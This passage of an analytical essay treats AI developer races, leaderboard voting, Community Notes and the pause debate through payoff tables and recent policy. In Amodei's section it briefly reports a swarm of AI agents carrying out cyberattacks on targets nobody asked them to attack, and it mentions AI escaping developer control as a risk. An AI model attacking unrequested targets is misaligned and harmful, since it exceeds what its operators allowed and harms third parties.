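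Arena's rules have become stricter about lucky scores. In May 2025, LMArena (2025) promised to label a score "provisional" only if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. Under the rules in force in autumn 2026, described in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena puts a similar label on any model that was tested anonymously, until enough new votes arrive after its release. Developers may still test several versions and keep the results private. Arena also promised in 2025 to publish all the votes behind the ranking, but under the newer rules it promises only a fraction of the data, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the scores.

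Careless voting is easier to document than rigging. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these voters favoured the reply on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies in the conversation. Arena now estimates both biases and corrects for them.

### Notes that need agreement across a divide

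The social network X has used a different voting rule for years. Volunteers in its Community Notes programme write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. The trial of a public constitution for a chatbot used a score with the same purpose.

In its basic form, the algorithm predicts how rater *u* will rate note *n*:

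$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the average rating, and *i<sub>u</sub>* measures how generous the rater is. The numbers *f<sub>u</sub>* and *f<sub>n</sub>* place the rater and the note on a line between two opposing camps, so their product is positive when both are on the same side. The algorithm finds this line from the ratings alone, without data on anyone's politics. *i<sub>n</sub>* is the approval that neither generosity nor loyalty to a camp explains, and the note appears if *i<sub>n</sub>* is high enough.

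Suppose 90 of a note's 100 raters belong to one camp.

| | Helpful, according to camp 1 (90 raters) | Helpful, according to camp 2 (10 raters) | All raters | Average of the two camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 90% | 10% | 82% | 50% |
| Note 2 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Note 1 wins a simple count. If the camps lie equally far from the centre of the line, the algorithm attributes the difference between them to loyalty and scores each note at roughly the average in the last column, so note 2 wins. A larger camp therefore cannot get a note published through numbers alone. Like the chatbot's constitution, however, the algorithm does not protect a minority spread evenly across both camps.

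Most Community Notes on X never appear publicly. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health and found that 87.9 percent never left the status "Needs More Ratings". At most 12.1 percent were therefore rated helpful or not helpful, and X shows only those rated helpful. Across all subjects, the share of notes rated helpful has been falling since May 2024, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025).

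Successful notes arrive late, after many of the people who will ever see the post have already seen it. For the health notes, the median wait was 10.4 hours from the post to the first note, and another 7.2 hours from a note to its verdict. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that successful notes on all subjects took a median of 6.2 hours, and an average of 21.7 hours, to reach helpful status after they were written. Notes written long after the post also succeeded less often.

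These figures could reflect either of the two ways a group can fail. The camps may be unable to agree, so a rule that requires agreement leaves most disputes undecided. Or too few people may rate notes, because rating takes effort and mostly benefits strangers. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) mentions both possibilities and finds that contributors concentrate on a small share of content. Some unseen notes may be wrong, redundant or attached to posts that needed no correction, and hiding those is a success. X publishes the ratings, so researchers could separate notes that few people rated from notes that many people rated and disagreed about.

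The programme had more than 133,000 contributors in November 2023, according to *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), but recent figures suggest that raters' time is becoming scarce. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the number of notes submitted grew by 59 percent while the number of ratings per note fell by 35 percent. The total number of ratings therefore grew by only about 3 percent (1.59 × 0.65 ≈ 1.03).

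X began letting AI programs write notes in 2025, while leaving the rating to people. That may explain part of the increase, but the totals do not separate notes written by people from those written by programs. If AI makes notes easier to write, X could receive many more drafts without showing readers many more notes, since each note still needs support from people in both camps.

### When writing costs almost nothing

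Employers' attention is limited too, and job applicants compete for it with cover letters. Tailoring a letter to the job used to take effort, so employers could learn something about the applicant from it. AI can now tailor a letter in seconds. Each applicant has a reason to use AI whatever the others do, as with the assistants that double-booked the tree inspector.

The best evidence comes from Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short-term work. The site gave some of its workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) compares how letters changed over time for workers with and without access to the tool. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a change in the economy. Access to the tool made workers' letters more closely tailored to the job.

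After the site introduced its AI tool, the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52 percent. This figure compares two periods rather than two groups of workers, so other AI tools that spread at the same time could account for some of the drop. But the drop was immediate, which suggests that the site's own tool caused much of it. The drop was larger among experienced employers, and employers began to rely more on workers' records of past jobs.

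Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same site to estimate effects on the whole market. Before language models, employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers with tailored applications, but afterwards they were not. Galdin and Silbert then simulated a model of the market in which letters carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. These percentages are predictions that depend on the model's assumptions about how workers and employers behave.

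Some people gain from this result, so it does not quite fit the definition of a collective-action problem given at the start. Less able workers get more jobs, and everybody spends less time on letters. Able workers and employers suffer most of the harm. An agreement to write letters by hand would fail because every applicant would be tempted to cheat and many would not want the agreement in the first place. Judging applicants by their past jobs restores some of the lost information, but probably hurts able people who are new to the site.

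Volunteers who maintain free software can receive more AI-generated security reports than they can handle. Suppose a project pays $500 for each security flaw that outsiders report. Someone asks an AI system to scan the code and forwards whatever it finds, which takes one minute per report. If one report in twenty is correct, the sender earns an average of $25 per report. If checking a report takes half an hour, maintainers spend ten hours checking reports for every real flaw they confirm. More accurate AI systems reduce the time wasted on false reports, but they also find more real flaws, which the same few people have to repair. A refundable deposit would discourage careless reports but would not reduce the number of correct ones.

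Public question-and-answer sites can lose contributions when users turn to chatbots. A programmer who asks a chatbot instead of posting on a site such as Stack Overflow gets an answer sooner, but leaves no public answer for later readers or for the developers who train models on such sites. Each private question does others very little harm, but if nearly everyone asks in private, the public record stops growing, and chatbots have fewer human answers to learn from when a new programming language appears. New questions on Stack Overflow have fallen steeply since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but they were already declining. To measure AI's effect, researchers therefore have to compare the site with similar ones whose users have less access to chatbots or less use for them.

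### What real use adds to proofs and games

The Borda theorem establishes that extra copies can reorder a ranking. Whether this weakness matters depends on how many versions developers enter and how close the scores are. Records from Arena showed that developers were entering dozens of versions and that a few points separated one place from the next. Real use also reveals responses that formal models left out. Employers turned to work histories, Arena changed its labels, and OpenAI withdrew a product, whereas players in a laboratory game usually cannot leave, change the rules or find another source of information.

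In deployed systems, several things change at once, and the company that runs the system usually holds the data. Releasing a feature to only some users, as Freelancer.com did, makes the cause of a change much easier to identify. OpenAI also compared users of its new model with users of the old one, but the comparison misled the company because it measured what people liked that week. A useful trial needs a comparison group and an outcome that people would still care about months later. When the harm falls on a shared resource, the trial also has to include people who never used the product. If half of a town's residents receive an assistant that double-books, comparing them with the other half will make the assistant look good, because both halves wait in the same longer queue. Researchers would have to give the assistant to everyone in some towns and to nobody in others.

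## The collective-action problem among AI developers

OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of ChatGPT without needing anyone else's agreement. But other dangers, such as AI systems that help people build biological weapons or that escape their developers' control, depend on what every leading developer does. A company that spends six more months on testing bears all the losses from the delay, while everyone shares the added safety. If a rival uses those months to release a less carefully tested system, the world may be no safer. So all the companies could want more caution, and each could still be less cautious than it wants to be.

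### A race in which caution costs speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave the best-known model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In it, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins and there is no disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

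Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The rival can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, which would give it a payoff of almost *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore prefers to undercut the leader whenever *s* is larger than Δ/*e*, so the most safety the leader can afford is

$$s_{\max}=\min\left(1,\frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

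With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity cuts that chance to 20 percent. If the teams are level, neither can maintain any safety, however low their enmity.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that knowing more about the race can make it more dangerous. When skills are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 0.5, two teams that know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, both choose full safety. If their skills become public, the average chance of disaster is at least 42 percent, because the teams often turn out to be close in skill. Adding competitors can also increase the danger. Five teams that know nothing about anyone's skill choose a safety level of only 0.4 out of 1.

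In the model, one developer wins the only prize, and every precaution slows development. Real developers sell products to customers who want reliability, so some safety work pays for itself. The finding about information also concerns knowing how far rivals have got, not how careful they are.

### Two games that look the same from outside

A developer that refuses to slow down unilaterally could be in either of two situations. Both tables show one developer's payoffs, and its rival faces the same choice. The first situation is a prisoner's dilemma.

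| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 8 | 2 |
| Rush | 10 | 4 |

Rushing earns a developer 2 more whatever its rival does, so both rush and get 4 each, although each would have got 8 if both had been careful. In the second table, only the payoff for rushing against a careful rival is different. A developer that does this wins customers but also runs a greater risk of an accident that would ruin it.

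| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 8 | 2 |
| Rush | 6 | 4 |

This is a coordination game, in which a developer does best by being careful only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to be careful too. With four rivals, any one of them can spoil the result by rushing. If each is independently 80 percent likely to be careful, the chance that all four are is only 41 percent.

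*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) lists five things that make developers more likely to cooperate, each of which corresponds to something in these tables: trust in one another, a larger benefit from mutual caution (the 8), a smaller loss from being the only careful developer (the 2), a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival (the 10 or the 6), and greater harm to everyone from a general rush (the 4). A government that made careless developers pay for accidents could turn the first table into the second by reducing the 10.

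Developers in either game would refuse to slow down alone, because 4 beats 2 in both tables. Their behavior is more informative when they have good reason to believe that their rivals are being careful, or when they are so far ahead that their rivals hardly matter. If they slow down then, the coordination game in the second table is closer to the truth. If they break an agreement even though inspectors have confirmed that the others are keeping it, the prisoner's dilemma in the first table is closer. The difference matters for policy because reliable inspections could be enough to solve the coordination game, while the prisoner's dilemma also needs penalties.

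Repeating the first game can create a penalty for cheating, because each company can threaten to rush in every later round if the other rushes once. Cheating then earns 10 once and 4 in each later round, instead of a steady 8, so cooperating is worthwhile as long as there is at least a one-in-three chance of another round. The forum post *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* objects that the AI race may not keep repeating. Past some level of capability, the leader might improve so fast that the others give up, leaving nobody to retaliate. The post overstates what cooperation requires mathematically, since there need not be any chance that the game lasts forever. But a narrower version of its objection is sound, because the threat of later punishment would deter nobody if one secret breach could win the race outright.

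### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under it, the company would strengthen its safeguards as its models reached set levels of capability, and would stop developing and releasing models if the safeguards weren't ready in time. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

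Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that tests had often failed to establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that politics had turned against regulation, and that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. The research organisation RAND had called one security standard that Anthropic considered, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". In the policy's introduction, Anthropic calls the difficulty a collective-action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). Anthropic adds that this has not yet happened, so the change is evidence only of what it expected competition to do to a careful company.

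The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| When AI can ... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | keep its existing protections or improve them | show that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
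| replace the rare experts needed to make new ones | apply protections of that strength to more uses, and advise governments | show the same for well-funded teams, which probably requires much stronger security |
| automate the work of large research teams | pursue ambitious security projects, monitor its own AI development closely and publish reports | show that not even leading states or malicious insiders could use the AI to cause a catastrophe |

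The old promise was weaker than it looked because, from its second version, the policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could relax them if others did not follow, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and will add to them if others do or if it has a clear lead. The two rules give the same result when all developers know what the others are doing, but when none of them can tell, only the old rule kept the strong safeguards in place.

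An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in response to competitors. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the strictest promises apply only to models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no rival will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, it will match their safeguards, delaying if necessary. In other cases, when a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises only to make a significant effort to match it, and won't necessarily delay anything.

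These promises fit the coordination game well. They commit Anthropic to caution in exactly the cases where caution would benefit it, and a company that expected to exploit a careful rival would have little reason to make them. But Anthropic judges for itself whether the evidence is strong enough, and a single secretive competitor can prevent the matching promise from applying. It would not help much if every developer made the matching promise, since each could wait for proof that the others had moved first.

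The policy also lets Anthropic defend a release by arguing that its models add little to a danger that others create anyway. Suppose five developers each contribute two percentage points of a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. Each can truthfully report that if it stopped, the risk would still be 8 percent, but if all five continue for that reason, the risk stays at 10 percent. To limit this reasoning, Anthropic requires itself to publish the comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to promote regulation. If the argument plays a major part in a decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve it.

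Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted it, with reservations. A pause would have shown governments that a leading company considered the danger serious, and they doubt that a report admitting high risk would have the same effect. Other companies may also use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own promises. But Williams and Freund had never thought an actual pause likely, and they prefer honest limits to a promise that Anthropic would break. The old rules had also given the company a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have had such serious consequences. Existing safeguards stayed in place, and the new risk reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. However, Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work, and Williams and Freund argue that a company that blames a collective-action problem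 ought to campaign harder for the regulation that would solve it.

Anthropic has amended the policy several times since. In April it made clear that it might pause even in cases the appendix does not cover, and it now writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so. That wording leaves the decision to Anthropic, so a rival cannot rely on it to pause.

### Rivals who agree in public

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, senior staff at Google and Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories warned that automated AI research could make capabilities grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort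 to develop the tools for slowing down together.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Such common knowledge can help in a coordination game, but it achieves nothing by itself in a prisoner's dilemma. Signing also required little commitment, because the employees asked only for the option of slowing down and their signatures did not bind their employers.

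Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and called for slower progress. Two things had changed his mind. AI was increasingly speeding up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He argued that an extra year or two spent on safety research could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps, which need progressively wider agreement:

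- Each company gives outside evaluators access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The order makes sense because the evaluators would supply the evidence that the later agreements depend on. The second step is legally difficult because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Amodei accepts that some of the most useful forms of coordination would need government support. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that his rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to his proposal.

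The White House has since backed something like his first step in its Accord on Super Intelligence, which advocated similar steps across the industry (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Outside evaluators who publish their findings could be enough if developers face a coordination game, but in a prisoner's dilemma the accord would also need penalties.

In the same essay, published at the end of November, Amodei proposes legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself, but he rejects stopping or pausing as infeasible and undesirable. He also defends what he calls a race to the top. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. In the payoff tables, this would raise the value of being careful when others are not. It probably works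 best for practices that recruits can see and competitors can copy cheaply, whereas a long delay is expensive and would not appeal to most customers. Amodei admits a tension, because the method works better for the leading company, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

Developers who agree in public may also disagree about what to do. Leicht complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knows what "pacing" means or how it would work. A limit on computing power, a wait before each release and a ban on automated AI research would hurt different companies, and each could support pacing while opposing the version that would hurt it most. In that case they would have a social-choice problem as well as a collective-action problem, because they would first have to agree on which limit to adopt.

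### Whether one company should stop first

The blogger Scott Alexander complained for some time that opponents of an AI pause kept attacking a proposal nobody was making. In his invented dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, one speaker proposes that America and China both stop training new models, and the other keeps replying that China would race ahead if America stopped alone. Alexander accepts that there are real objections to a joint pause, for instance that China might refuse or secretly cheat.

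By the autumn of 2026, however, some people did want companies to stop alone. Alexander's *Against SURA* criticises their view, "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", which holds that companies worried about AI should stop, and their worried employees should quit, even if they expect the race to continue without them. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander's argument is that a mutual pause (Plan A) would be best but probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of a good outcome lies in a fallback (Plan C), in which the developers who take the danger most seriously are still among the leaders when it matters. If those developers stop or lose their most worried staff, he argues, the fallback gets worse.

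Mowshowitz agrees that a mutual pause probably won't happen and that much of the hope therefore lies in the fallback. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks a reasonable amount of stopping and quitting would probably help both plans, since it also alerts the public and politicians. The two disagree partly because they have different amounts of quitting in mind. Losing every careful company at once would badly damage the fallback, while a few resignations might do it little harm and attract a lot of attention.

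In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) objects that Alexander chose the weakest kind of pause to attack. He proposes that one leading company stop its capabilities research, move the staff to safety and product work, and resume if its pause does not lead others to pause. The first payoff table shows why resuming matters. If its numbers are treated as monthly payoffs over two years, a company that pauses for three months while its rival rushes gets 2 a month instead of 4, so it loses 6. If the rival then joins and both stay careful for the other 21 months, the company gains 4 a month, or 84 in all. The trial is worthwhile if the rival has more than about a 7 percent chance of joining.

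The rival has a reason to join even though this is a prisoner's dilemma. It earns 10 a month during the trial, but if it refuses to join, the first company resumes and both get 4, whereas joining brings it 8. If the first company promised to stop forever, the rival would lose that reason, because it could go on earning 10. Irving's version therefore avoids the main objection to stopping alone.

The calculation for a three-month trial assumes that a company can resume where it left off, with its customers and researchers still there. If the delay also did lasting damage worth 40, the chance of the rival joining would have to be at least 55 percent to justify the trial. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long pseudonymous critique, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month when it needs one. If so, a three-month trial would put Anthropic behind. The rival could also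 join publicly and continue in secret, so the trial needs some form of inspection.

Irving also disputes that conditional promises are easier to obtain than a pause, although that would seem to follow from the fact that a company willing to stop alone should be willing to stop if others do. He argues that a conditional promise obliges a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing, which companies seldom do. A company that stops alone can also define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, without negotiating a definition with others. Anthropic's appendix supports his point about evidence. It depends on "strong evidence" about every relevant competitor, and Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies.

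When a trial pause is due to end, it raises the same ambiguity as a conditional promise. If one rival has halved its training and another has only promised to, the company that paused must still decide whether they have followed. Under a conditional promise, everyone keeps training during this uncertainty, whereas under a trial pause one company has already stopped. People who fear a careless race more than a lost lead will therefore prefer the trial pause, and those with the opposite fear will prefer the promise. Neither is strictly easier to obtain, because a promise is easier to sign but a pause is easier to recognise once it has begun.

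In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) suggests much the same sequence for a whole country. The United States would pause AI research to show China it was serious, and negotiate hard. It would resume only if China was determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it safely could. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead, so a slowdown within one country could not be enough.

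Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that the fallback amounts to the same thing as openly trying to dominate, because in both cases the people who consider themselves the good ones build dangerous AI as fast as they can. The race model partly supports this complaint, since each team that minds losing cuts its own safety, whether it minds out of greed or distrust of the others. In a reply quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander answered that his first choice is a mutual pause and his second is a pause agreed among the most safety-minded companies. He and Irving therefore both want some companies to stop before the whole world agrees, but they disagree about whether one company should stop before the others.

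### Who gains from restraint

Calls for restraint from the leading company invite suspicion. Karpf grants that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. He doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Rules that large companies can easily afford but small ones can't would protect the leaders from newcomers, whatever the leaders intended. A draft bill leaked from Anthropic added to the suspicion. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the bill was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

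The benefit to leading developers from coordination is weak evidence about whether their support for it is sincere. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company trying to protect its position would want that, but so would a sincere one caught in a prisoner's dilemma, since acting together lets developers be careful without losing ground. The details of a proposal are more informative. A limit that applies only to the most capable models burdens the leader most, while a fixed licence fee for every developer burdens it least, so a leader's support for the limit is better evidence of sincerity than its support for the fee.

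Stated motives are poor evidence because any developer can announce that it would slow down if the others did, and as long as the others don't, it doesn't have to follow through. Actions that would hurt an insincere company are better evidence, such as giving outsiders access they can use against it, backing penalties that would apply to itself, or slowing down while clearly ahead. Anthropic has given outsiders some access of this kind by starting work with embedded evaluators. Its promise about slowing down while clearly ahead remains untested.

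Racing does not prove that a company is insincere either. In the first payoff table, a developer rushes whether it truly wants everyone to be careful or merely says so. CA23 infers from Anthropic's conduct that its real strategy is to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control and then spend its lead on safety research. That may be right, but a company that wanted a general slowdown and saw no way to get one might behave the same way. Conduct under competition shows what a company prefers among the options it has, and no company can choose a mutual slowdown by itself.

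Even a sincere agreement between developers may not be what the public wants. Companies in a cartel have also escaped a prisoner's dilemma, and their customers pay higher prices as a result. The payoff tables include only the developers' gains and losses. They omit patients who might die waiting for a medicine that AI could have found sooner, and people who have never used a chatbot but would be harmed by a disaster. Somebody has to weigh those interests before anyone can judge what speed of development is right, which is why Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly to set the pace.

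Deciding on a pace would not ensure that developers kept to it. Suppose a flawless vote established that people want every powerful model tested for an extra year, and every chief executive agreed. In the first table, each company would still gain by testing for less time than its rivals. A city that had carefully chosen its assistant's rules would be buying the underlying model from one of those companies, with however much testing the race had allowed.
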